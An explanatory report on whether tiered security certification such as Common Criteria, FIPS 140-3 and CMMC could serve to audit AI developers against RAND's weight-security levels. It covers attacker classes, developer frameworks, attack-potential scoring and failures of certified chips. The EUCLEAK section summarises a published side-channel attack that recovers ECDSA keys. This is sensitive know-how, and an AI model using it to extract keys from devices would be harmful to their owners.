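# Tiered security certification (Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3, CMMC) as a model for auditing how AI developers protect model weights

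## RAND's security levels and the three certification regimes

Tiered security certification grades how well a product or an organization protects something. An authorized body formally states that the product or organization met specific requirements on a specific date, and the requirements come in levels. Common Criteria grades the evaluation of IT products, FIPS 140-3 grades the hardware and software that performs encryption, and the US defense department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grades the companies that work for it. Developers of the most capable AI models have no equivalent certification, but they do have a graded scale for protecting model weights, which the nonprofit research organization RAND published in 2024. Some developers cite it when they describe their own security. The older regimes offer a good deal of experience, much of it unhappy, that bears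 on whether anyone could usefully certify a developer against that scale.

### Model weights and their theft

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrated on them because producing them takes all the expensive inputs to a model: computing, training data and improvements in method. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs. To run the model, the thief needs only to know its architecture (its structure before training, which the weights themselves may reveal) and pay for computing, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

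A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off a user, but it can't supervise a thief who has the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on the highest of RAND's levels, adds in *Security* (2025) that whoever holds the weights can strip out the safety training. No one can recall the weights, either. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by early 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports on a Meta model and a Mistral model.

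Weights are easier to protect than most other confidential information at an AI company. Few employees need to read them in full, and they take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, whereas an engineer can remember a model's architecture. RAND excludes models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, because there is nothing left to protect.

### Five attackers, five levels

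RAND sorted hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions, which are more concrete than most summaries of them.

| Attacker class | Yardstick for a single operation | Matching level |
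|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal attack infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
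| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

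The steps between levels are uneven. From SL1 to SL5, the attacker's budget grows tenfold, then a hundredfold, then tenfold, then a hundredfold again. The level numbers rank the levels but are a poor guide to the gaps between them, so a developer "between SL3 and SL4" could be almost anywhere in that range.

The wording is also looser at the top. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most of its attackers, while for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system does so. The definitions put no figure on "likely". This matters because RAND scored the feasibility of attacks one operation at a time and warned that the odds change when many operations are likely. A defense that stops 99 of every 100 operations of a given class would still have about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once against 100 independent attempts. The definition leaves open whether that counts as "likely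 thwarting" the class, so an auditor would have to decide.

### Recommendations, with nobody to certify them

For each security level, RAND lists concrete measures, which it calls a benchmark. To build these lists, RAND collected 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. It then assigned measures against each attack to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack, and adjusted the results after further rounds of consultation.

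Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and basic staff training. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3, the developer runs a program against insider threats, lets authorized staff reach the weights only through interfaces that resist copying, and maintains two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. SL5 calls for eight layers and storage on a completely isolated network. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

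RAND offers the benchmarks as information for security teams to adapt as they see fit, and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, calls the benchmarks "preliminary" and says they describe systems that "roughly achieve" each level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the disclaimer for their own lists two years later.

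The experts' answers to RAND support this caution. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed more fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If an auditor used the benchmarks as a checklist, the ones with the most expert agreement behind them would therefore be at the levels that matter least against a hostile state.

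RAND wrote the scale but does not inspect anyone, and its 2026 follow-up does not set up assessors. No organization is publicly known to issue certificates against the scale, though there are proposals to certify AI developers. The public has only informed guesses. In May 2025, Thiergart, whose group of about 40 people wants to give US companies the option of SL5 within three years, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun parts of SL4 and some were much lower. She said that nobody states this publicly and that the estimate was her own. It is now well over a year old, and outsiders cannot check it.

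The follow-up also makes the word "level" more ambiguous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and add ISL1 to ISL5 for "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make models better. Their example is a developer that aims for WSL4 while staying at ISL2. Once it reached WSL4, that developer could truthfully say it was at level 4, but the claim would mislead anyone worried about its research secrets.

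### What developers claim about themselves

Most large developers now publish a safety framework, which describes the dangers they watch for in their models and how they will respond. These frameworks commonly include protection of the weights. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found it in 11 of the policies it compared, while 9 set capability thresholds. These counts do not show how the promised protections relate to RAND's security levels.

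Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites RAND. Version 3.1, dated April 17, is the newest version the company lists. It recommends a security level for each capability at which a model could do severe harm. The recommendation is "Security Level 2+" for a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. The company adds that the whole field must take on the level 4 recommendation.

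In a footnote on its level numbers, Google DeepMind says it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks, and quotes RAND's own disclaimer as the reason. That is a fair reading of RAND, but it leaves outsiders without a list to check the claim against, because the company commits itself to an outcome (this class of attacker will probably fail) and chooses the measures itself. "Level 2+" is harder still to match to RAND's levels. Google DeepMind defines it as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. RAND classes those attackers as OC3 and defines SL3 as stopping them. Yet Google DeepMind has a separate, higher level 3, which adds further measures against data theft and against any one person acting alone.

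The recommended level is not binding. Google DeepMind may go ahead with a model whose security falls short of it if the company judges that security adequate on other grounds, such as that it matches what others apply to similar models. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new level but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The objection seems right about model weights. The company mentions penetration tests of its infrastructure but does not report the results or say who would notice if security fell below a given level.

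Anthropic uses the scale differently. By its own account, its original 2023 policy promised stricter safeguards, including safeguards against weight theft, if a model passed certain capability levels. The company rewrote this policy in version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, reports that Anthropic now considers some of the old commitments sensible only if competitors match them, and gives a RAND security level as an example. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that the company names SL4 in its recommendations to the industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective July 8, 2026, still opens with a section of such recommendations. In a separate roadmap, Anthropic says its own security aim is to prevent the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models.

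A developer can cite a RAND level in its documents as a goal it has adopted for certain models, or as advice to everyone. A hasty reader could mistake either for a claim that the company has reached that level.

### The vocabulary of certification

The older regimes have terms for what these documents leave vague. A *control* is any technical or organizational measure meant to reduce a security risk, and every entry in RAND's benchmarks is a control or a bundle of them. An *assessor* is the person or firm that examines whether the controls exist and work. *Accreditation* is formal recognition, by a body with authority over assessors, that an assessor is competent to do this. *Scope* is the set of systems, sites, people and versions that the examination covers.

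*Assurance* means the grounds for believing that a security claim is true, as distinct from how much security is claimed. A developer that announces SL4 and offers only its word makes a larger claim, but provides less assurance, than one that announces SL2 and lets a team of outsiders attack its defenses for six months. RAND's levels grade how much security is claimed, while some certification schemes grade assurance, and people who see only a number on a certificate confuse the two.

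### Three regimes that issue certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. More than two dozen governments have agreed to recognize one another's certificates. The governments that issue certificates run national schemes that license private laboratories to examine products. A certificate covers one exact version and configuration of a product, and certifies the claims in the product's own security documentation. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, grade the depth and rigor of the examination. No general law requires vendors to hold a certificate, but government buyers often require one, as the United States does for many commercial security products in its national security systems.

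FIPS 140-3 is a 2019 US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that performs cryptographic functions inside a declared boundary. It has four levels. The US standards institute NIST and a Canadian partner agency run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which certifies modules based on tests by accredited laboratories. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information must use validated modules, so in practice anyone who wants to sell to them must use validated modules too. RAND mentions the standard as an example of a narrow framework that is clearer because the things it covers are similar.

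CMMC is the youngest of the three and the only one that certifies organizations. The US defense department created it to check that its contractors protect the government information they hold. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for ordinary contract information. Levels 2 and 3 protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but must be protected under government rules. Level 2 is based on the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Contractors and subcontractors need the level named in their contract. Depending on the level and the contract, they assess themselves, hire an authorized private assessor, or are assessed by the department. The suspension of third-party assessments in July 2026 made this arrangement uncertain.

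| | Who runs it | What it certifies | Levels | Who must hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | National schemes under an international agreement | One version and configuration of an IT product | 7 | Vendors whose government buyers demand it |
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST and its Canadian partner | A cryptographic module inside a declared boundary | 4 | Vendors of modules that protect US federal agencies' sensitive information |
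| CMMC | US defense department | A contractor's protection of government information | 3 | Defense contractors and subcontractors, as the contract specifies |
| RAND's scale, for comparison | No certifying body | Nothing so far | 5 | Nobody |

RAND's scale already borrows from CMMC. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures of SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and "future implementation" of those in CMMC Level 3. These are two of about forty entries in the benchmark, so a developer with the highest CMMC certificate would have covered only part of SL3. The certificate would not show, for example, whether the developer's researchers can copy the weights through the tools they use every day.

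RAND's levels also don't fit a certificate that says "this developer meets level N", because RAND defined them for a system. It considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A developer has many models and may keep them in all five. It could hold one model at SL3 in its own data center while a forgotten copy sits on a less secure server, and RAND states explicitly that such a copy undoes the rest of the protection. Whether a reader can rely on the certificate therefore depends on how the level is defined, what was examined, who examined it and when.

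## What a Common Criteria assurance level measures

A security level can grade how many protections a product has, how closely someone examined it, or how strong an attacker it can withstand. RAND's levels are based on the strength of the attacker, while the evaluation assurance levels (EALs) of Common Criteria are based mainly on how closely the product was examined. But each EAL also includes a test against an attacker of a stated strength. That test is the closest thing in the older regimes to what an auditor of a RAND level would need.

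### From the Orange Book to separate scales

The US defense department issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in 1983 and revised them in 1985. People called it the Orange Book, after the color of its cover. It sorted computer systems into seven classes, from lowest to highest: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1.

Most steps up this ladder required both more features and more scrutiny. A C2 system had to identify individual users and log what they did. A B1 system also had to label data by sensitivity and enforce access rules that users could not override. At B2, the developer had to supply a formal model of the security policy and search for covert channels, which are hidden paths through which a program can leak data. Only the last step, from B3 to A1, kept the same features and added only scrutiny, in the form of mathematical verification of the system's design.

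This bundle made sense for military computers full of classified files, but a firewall or a payment card has no use for sensitivity labels, so its vendor could not reach a high class however thoroughly evaluators examined it. Four European governments separated features from assurance in their own criteria in 1991, and Common Criteria, which merged the European and North American approaches later in the decade, kept them separate. A product's features now appear in its Security Target, which the vendor normally writes, and the EAL measures how thoroughly the evaluator examined the product. An EAL4 firewall and an EAL4 database may therefore share few security functions.

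### What the evaluator receives at each level

Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines each evaluation assurance level (EAL) as a package of requirements. Some govern the evidence the developer must supply, and others govern what the evaluator does with it. The AVA_VAN requirements cover vulnerability analysis, the evaluator's own search for ways to break the product. They have five grades, each of which sets the attack potential, or effort, that the product must resist.

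| Level and official name | What the evaluator works from, beyond the level below | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | The product, its user guidance and a basic description of its interfaces | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| EAL2, structurally tested | A basic design, a description of the security architecture, the developer's test results | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
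| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller design, proof that the tests cover the security functions, controls at the development site | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A design broken into modules, and source code | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | A design in a structured notation with defined meanings, and well-structured code | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
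| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, a complete mapping of the code to the design | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A mathematical presentation of the high-level design | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

At EAL1, a laboratory can evaluate a product without the developer's help, by testing it against its documentation and looking for publicly known flaws. From EAL2 up, the developer has to cooperate, and the evaluator repeats a sample of the developer's tests. Evaluators first examine source code at EAL4, where the developer makes the code for all the security functions available and the evaluator studies part of it. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a vendor can probably afford to add to an existing product line. Above that, the developer probably has to plan for the level from the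 start. At EAL7, the evaluator repeats all the developer's tests, and the level is practical only for products with narrow security functions that suit mathematical analysis.

The high Common Criteria levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the code, according to earlier work cited in *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an automated analysis of Common Criteria certificates. A vendor could therefore prove that a design enforces its policy and still make a mistake when building it.

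The last column of the table shows that the seven levels cover only four grades of attacker. A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, gives the evaluator more evidence but claims resistance to the same grade of attacker as before. The extra evidence may well raise the odds of finding a flaw, which is a gain in assurance.

Vendors can also add requirements to a package or substitute stronger ones, and they advertise the result with a plus sign. "EAL4+" can mean that the vendor has a procedure for fixing reported flaws, a common addition, or that the vendor replaced AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5, so the evaluator tested against a much stronger attacker. A buyer has to look up the list of components to find out which. The packages are still under revision, and a second edition of the part that contains them, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026),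 came out in April.

### How evaluators score an attack

The Common Methodology, the manual for evaluators that accompanies Common Criteria (2022), sets out the vulnerability analysis step by step. At AVA_VAN.4, the evaluator searches public sources such as research papers, then works systematically through all of the developer's evidence. From this the evaluator forms hypotheses, such as that malformed input could overflow a buffer and break down the separation between two processes. The evaluator considers ways to bypass, tamper with, directly attack, monitor or misuse the product, and writes penetration tests in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them. AVA_VAN.5 follows the same steps as far as possible but assumes a more capable attacker.

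To decide whether a successful attack counts against the product, the evaluator scores the attack's difficulty on five factors. The points below come from the general table in version 3.1 of the Common Methodology (2017).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
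| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access to the product) | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-built 7, several kinds of custom-built 9 |

The sum falls into one of five bands: 0 to 9 is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product fails AVA_VAN.4 if the evaluator finds an exploitable attack that scores below 20, the start of the High band. The cutoffs for the other levels are 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, and 25 for AVA_VAN.5.

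A hypothetical network device limits how much data can leave a data center. An expert (6 points) spends six weeks (7) looking for a flaw in it, using a design document that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3). The attack itself requires less than a day's access to the device (1) and an ordinary computer (0). The total is 17, which is Moderate. If this is the easiest attack the evaluator can find, the device passes AVA_VAN.3 and could hold an EAL4 certificate, but it fails AVA_VAN.4.

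Now suppose the expert publishes a tool that automates the attack. A proficient user (3) with the same access (1) can then break the device in an afternoon. The total is 4, so the device would fail every grade, though it has not changed. The methodology notes that attack tools on the internet can substantially increase what a given attacker can do.

The scores also depend a good deal on the evaluator's judgment. If a second evaluator thought a merely proficient attacker (3) could have found the original flaw within a month (4), the total would be 11 instead of 17, and the device would fail AVA_VAN.3 too. Certification bodies use worked examples to try to keep evaluators consistent. IPA, the Japanese agency that helps maintain Common Criteria, includes attack scenarios with sample calculations in its guide to vulnerability assessment.

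A product can pass a grade even if the evaluator finds vulnerabilities, provided that exploiting them takes more effort than the grade covers. The evaluator's report lists these as "residual vulnerabilities", but according to guidance from FMV, the Swedish defense procurement agency, it needs to include only those in the next band up. At AVA_VAN.2, the report would include a weakness with an Enhanced-Basic score but could omit one with a Moderate score. Either would interest a customer who faces a stronger attacker than the grade assumes.

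### RAND's attackers on the same scale

RAND described its classes of attacker by people, time and money, so they can be roughly converted into Common Criteria points. The table below counts "several days" as up to a week, "several weeks" as up to a month and "several months" as four months. It assigns zero points for knowledge and access. The expertise and equipment levels are guesses based on RAND's definitions.

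| RAND class | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: one amateur, several days | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Basic |
| OC2: one professional, several weeks | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | Enhanced-Basic |
| OC3: ten professionals, several months | 13 | 8 | 4 | 25 | Beyond High |
| OC4: 100 specialists, a year | 19 | 8 | 9 | 36 | Beyond High |
| OC5: 1,000 specialists, several years | 19 | 8 | 9 | 36 | Beyond High |

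The scales match reasonably well for OC1 and OC2. OC3 is borderline, because its total drops to 22, which is High, if "several months" means three. Common Criteria can't distinguish OC4 from OC5. Both get the same score because the points for time stop rising after six months and the points for expertise stop at "experts in several fields". The scoring also has no entry for budget, headcount, or powers that only a state has.

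A product can therefore earn AVA_VAN.5, the top grade in Common Criteria, even though the evaluator knows of an attack that an OC3 crime syndicate could carry out. That grade would not establish that the product meets SL3, let alone SL4.

The Common Criteria score can overstate how hard an attack is for insiders, whom RAND also places in OC3. An attack that requires the manufacturer's most closely held design information gets 11 points for it, because an outsider would have to obtain that information. An employee may already have it. If an attack totals 26 points with those 11 included, it would not count against a product at AVA_VAN.5, but for that employee the total is 15, which is Moderate. Anyone who used the method to audit an AI developer would have to score each attack again from the position of a researcher or a system administrator.

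The evaluator also assesses one product in the surroundings its documentation assumes, and can exclude an attack that those surroundings would stop. Common Criteria gives the example of a weakness to tampering, which may not count when only authorized users can physically reach the product. This is sensible for a product because the vendor doesn't control the customer's building. But a state that wants model weights can attack the building, the staff, the delivery truck and the product in turn, and keep going for years. Like RAND's feasibility ratings, the scores cover one attack at a time and don't measure the odds that a whole campaign would succeed.

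### "Substantial" and "high" in Europe

The European Union has attached simpler labels to the attacker grades. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines three assurance levels, called "basic", "substantial" and "high". EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and uses the upper two. A "substantial" certificate corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and a "high" certificate to AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

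For a buyer, this improves on the EAL because the label reflects the strength of the attacker rather than the volume of paperwork. But "high" covers a wide range of resistance. The easiest known attack must score at least 14 at AVA_VAN.3 and at least 25 at AVA_VAN.5. Under the Act, "high" is meant to address state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. That is hard to reconcile with AVA_VAN.3, which assumes an attacker with only Enhanced-Basic potential, roughly a competent professional with a month to work.

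EUCC is stricter about the top two grades, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, which it generally reserves for product types with agreed evaluation methods, chiefly smart cards and similar chips, and hardware in tamper-resistant boxes.

### Two flaws in highly certified chips

Those chips are the best test of whether a high grade predicts resistance to attack, because laboratories have evaluated so many of them at the top of the scale. The German manufacturer Infineon has had two serious failures.

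The first, known as ROCA, became public in 2017. Infineon's software library generated RSA keys, which are used for encryption and signatures, from prime numbers that shared a hidden structure. Anyone with a public key could recognize the structure and, for several common key lengths, work out the private key with a practical amount of computation and without physical access to the chip.

ROCA affected Estonia's national identity cards. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom had helped discover the flaw, later traced how the warning failed to reach the government. An Austrian provider had reported the problem to EU member states on June 20, 2017, but its memo named two certified products that Estonia did not use. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and the government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in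 which people could vote online with those cards. The certificates were public, but they did not directly link the products named in the memo to Estonia's chip.

There is no good count of the evaluations in which laboratories missed ROCA. The closest figures are for the flaw's reach. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to it and found 119 others that refer to those 16, though some of the 119 may be for products that do not contain a vulnerable one.

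*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes the other failure. It showed how to copy the private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to sign in to online accounts, by exploiting a flaw in the Infineon chip inside. Roche estimates that laboratories evaluated the affected chips and library about 80 times between 2010 and 2024, always at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Certification bodies also approved a little under 30 smaller updates to the certificates.

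The attack exploits a well-known weakness of ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip picks a secret random number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*

where *h* is a digest of the message, *d* is the private key, *r* is the other half of the signature and *N* is a public constant. Someone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and get the private key: *d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*. Infineon's chip computed *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's ancient algorithm for common divisors, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. A probe held near the chip could pick up these differences from its electromagnetic emissions. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to protect it. The company's fix was to make it longer.

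Finding all this took Roche two years, with long pauses, and he needed a cheaper smart card with a similar chip to practice on. Carrying out the attack takes a few minutes with the device and then about 24 hours of computation, which Roche thought more engineering could cut to under an hour. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus about €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that was probably unnecessary. The attacker must also open the device's case and steal the account's password if it uses one.

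The 80 evaluations were not 80 independent attempts, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, issued every certificate in Roche's list for the older chip family, and some chips have five or seven successive certificates. An evaluator re-examining a familiar chip has good reason to concentrate on what has changed. If the first evaluators judged the inversion step safe, later evaluators could easily have accepted that judgment.

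They also had some grounds for it. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on this version of the algorithm, and quotes a 2020 paper that described it as safe. But the laboratories had the source code and Roche did not. Roche first noticed that the duration of such a sensitive operation varied at all, and someone with the code could have noticed this in far less than two years.

heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported that some products certified by the BSI apparently had the flaw and, once the attack was public, needed new certificates because they met the criteria only with updated software.

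Combining certified parts can also introduce vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified smart card that was vulnerable to the Minerva timing attack. Its certified cryptographic library offered "secure" functions and "fast" ones, and the library's Security Target documented that the fast ones had no protection against certain attacks. The card's developer had probably called the fast functions by mistake.

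### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Individual failures can't show whether high levels help on average. To find out, Janovsky and colleagues matched Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of reported flaws and their severity scores. Of the 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates they collected, 362 had at least one known vulnerability, and these 362 had 3,114 different vulnerabilities in total. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product received its certificate.

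The software linked 362 of the 5,356 certificates to a known vulnerability, but it could find a matching entry in the database's product catalog for only 684. Of the products it could look up, a little over half had a known vulnerability. The most common flaws were buffer overflows and badly checked input, much as in open-source software.

The researchers then compared each product's level with the vulnerabilities reported while its certificate was valid. They used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if a higher level always went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and 0 if there was no connection.

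| | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 (indistinguishable from chance) | −0.28 |
| AVA_VAN grade | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Scope of version tracking (ALC_CMS) | −0.07 | −0.35 |

Products with a higher EAL tended to have less severe reported vulnerabilities, but not fewer of them. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlation with severity strong, which seems generous, since a correlation of −0.34 accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in rank.

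It is also unclear why higher assurance levels correlate with milder flaws. Orderly version tracking correlates with milder flaws as closely as the search for vulnerabilities does, perhaps because careful developers do both, or perhaps only because the requirements are packaged into levels and tend to rise together. Vendors may also seek high levels mainly for simple products, where a severe flaw is less likely to begin with. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Popular products also attract more people looking for flaws, which further distorts the counts.

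The matching counts flaws anywhere in a product, including parts the evaluation left out. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a certified network camera whose evaluation treated the network connection as trusted and so probably did not test it. A flaw there is arguably not a failure of the evaluation, but the researchers answer that users expect the certificate to cover the product they bought.

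### The case for smart cards

The largest gap in these statistics is smart cards, where Common Criteria has its strongest claim to success. Janovsky and colleagues excluded them because the industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They found only two distinct smart card vulnerabilities in that database, one of which was ROCA.

Defenders of the system argue that smart-card evaluation differs in kind from other Common Criteria evaluation. Specialist laboratories physically attack the chips with probes, lasers and measuring equipment. Laboratories, manufacturers and certification bodies meet regularly to update a shared list of attacks. They also have their own version of the scoring table, which rates the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Separate ratings are a sensible way to handle the problem in the network-device example, where publication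 made a hard attack easy.

Roche, who breaks such chips professionally, largely takes this side. *EUCLEAK* describes the laboratories as highly skilled and the evaluations as the most thorough available. It recommends that people keep using an affected device rather than switch to one without such a chip. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the corrected library to check, but Roche declined, partly because the laboratories could check it better with the source code.

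This defense seems right but incomplete. Public breaks of top-graded chips are rare, and EUCLEAK took an expert two years. But few outsiders have the skill and equipment to look for flaws, so the rarity of breaks is weaker evidence of security than it appears. When a flaw is found, it tends to affect dozens of certified products because they share a library.

The success also depends on the smart card itself. Roche attributes much of the security of these chips to simplicity, because they generate keys, store them, sign things and do little else. A laboratory can also buy several identical samples and destroy some of them. An AI developer's computing clusters, software and staff are neither simple nor available as identical samples, and they change every week. Some of the components that RAND recommends are more like smart cards, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave, or the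 security functions of a chip that protects data during processing. A laboratory could attack those in the same way and give them a meaningful AVA_VAN grade, which an auditor of the whole developer could then use as evidence about one part of the defense.

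## Who decides what a Common Criteria certificate covers

The vendor normally writes the Security Target, so it can make its claims about the product broad or narrow. Two products can therefore earn the same EAL for claims of very different value. Governments have tried to limit vendors' freedom to choose their claims, with mixed results.

### The parts of a Security Target

The *target of evaluation* is the exact product, version and configuration being examined. The *threats* are the attacks the vendor claims the product counters. The *assumptions* are conditions the vendor takes for granted in the product's surroundings, such as a locked server room or a competent administrator. The *objectives* divide the work of countering the threats between the product and its surroundings. The *functional requirements* express the product's share of that work as functions a laboratory can test. The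 vendor picks most of these requirements from a catalogue in Common Criteria.

Suppose a vendor sells a file server to companies whose staff often work from home. The vendor could narrow every part of its Security Target.

| Part | A reasonable version | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | The server software with its remote-access feature | The same software without remote access |
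| Threats | Outsiders and employees try to read files without permission | Only outsiders try |
| Assumptions | Strangers can't enter the server room | Every computer that connects to the server is safe |
| Objectives | The server encrypts files that it sends | The customer arranges the encryption |
| Functional requirements | The server logs every attempt to open a file | The server logs only successful attempts |

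None of these changes would lower the product's EAL, and the narrower version would probably cost less to evaluate. The evaluator does check that every threat has an objective to counter it, but if one doesn't, the vendor can resolve the inconsistency by deleting the threat.

Some narrowing is sensible because no laboratory could examine a product in every configuration against every attacker. A fair test is whether the certificate covers the configuration that the intended users run and the attackers they face. A vendor can reasonably assume a locked room for a server in a data center but not for a payment terminal in a shop. A vendor can leave out a feature that all its customers switch off, but the file server's vendor can't reasonably leave out remote access. The certificate for the network camera that Janovsky and colleagues described fails this test for anyone who plugs the camera into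 an ordinary office network, because the evaluation treated the network connection as trusted.

A scope that fails this test misleads buyers whether or not the vendor meant it to. The vendor is gaming the certification if it knows that the scope leaves out its customers' real situation and advertises the level to them anyway. Outsiders can seldom prove what a vendor knew, so judging the scope is more practical.

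### Windows 2000 at EAL4

The best-known dispute about scope concerns Windows 2000, which received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002, with an added requirement for fixing reported flaws. After several years' work costing millions of dollars, Microsoft (2002) announced a certification for "the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The claim had some basis, because the laboratory, owned by the US contractor SAIC, examined whole networks of Windows computers as well as single machines, and its evaluation covered file encryption, virtual private networks and the central directory of user accounts.

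SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) defines the target of evaluation as three editions of Windows 2000, with Service Pack 3 and one other patch, on eight Compaq and Dell computer models. It excludes e-mail services, web-based applications, firewall functions and the service that issues digital certificates. It also excludes the cables and equipment between the computers, on the assumption that someone else protects them.

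Microsoft took the basic requirements from a Protection Profile, a set of requirements for a whole class of products, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had written for operating systems. The NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) carried over the requirements of the C2 class in the 1985 Orange Book. The NSA intended it for well-managed, non-hostile users and for protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It warned that the profile was not suitable for protecting against "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers".

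The profile lists no explicit threats, so SAIC added nine to the Security Target. One is a fake logon screen that collects passwords, and another is an unauthorized user who gains an administrator's powers. None of the nine specifies how skilled or well funded the attacker is. The profile's assumptions still applied, and four of them excluded many customers.

| Assumption | What it takes for granted | Who falls outside it |
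|---|---|---|
| A.COOP | Authorized users cooperate "in a benign environment" | A company with a dishonest employee |
| A.NO_EVIL_ADM | Administrators are neither careless nor hostile | A company whose administrator ignores the manual |
| A.PEER | All systems that communicate with Windows have the same management and security rules | Anyone who connects to the internet |
| A.LOCATE | The computers stay in facilities with controlled access | Anyone who takes a laptop home |

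The last assumption is especially odd because SAIC describes the Professional edition as suited to notebook computers.

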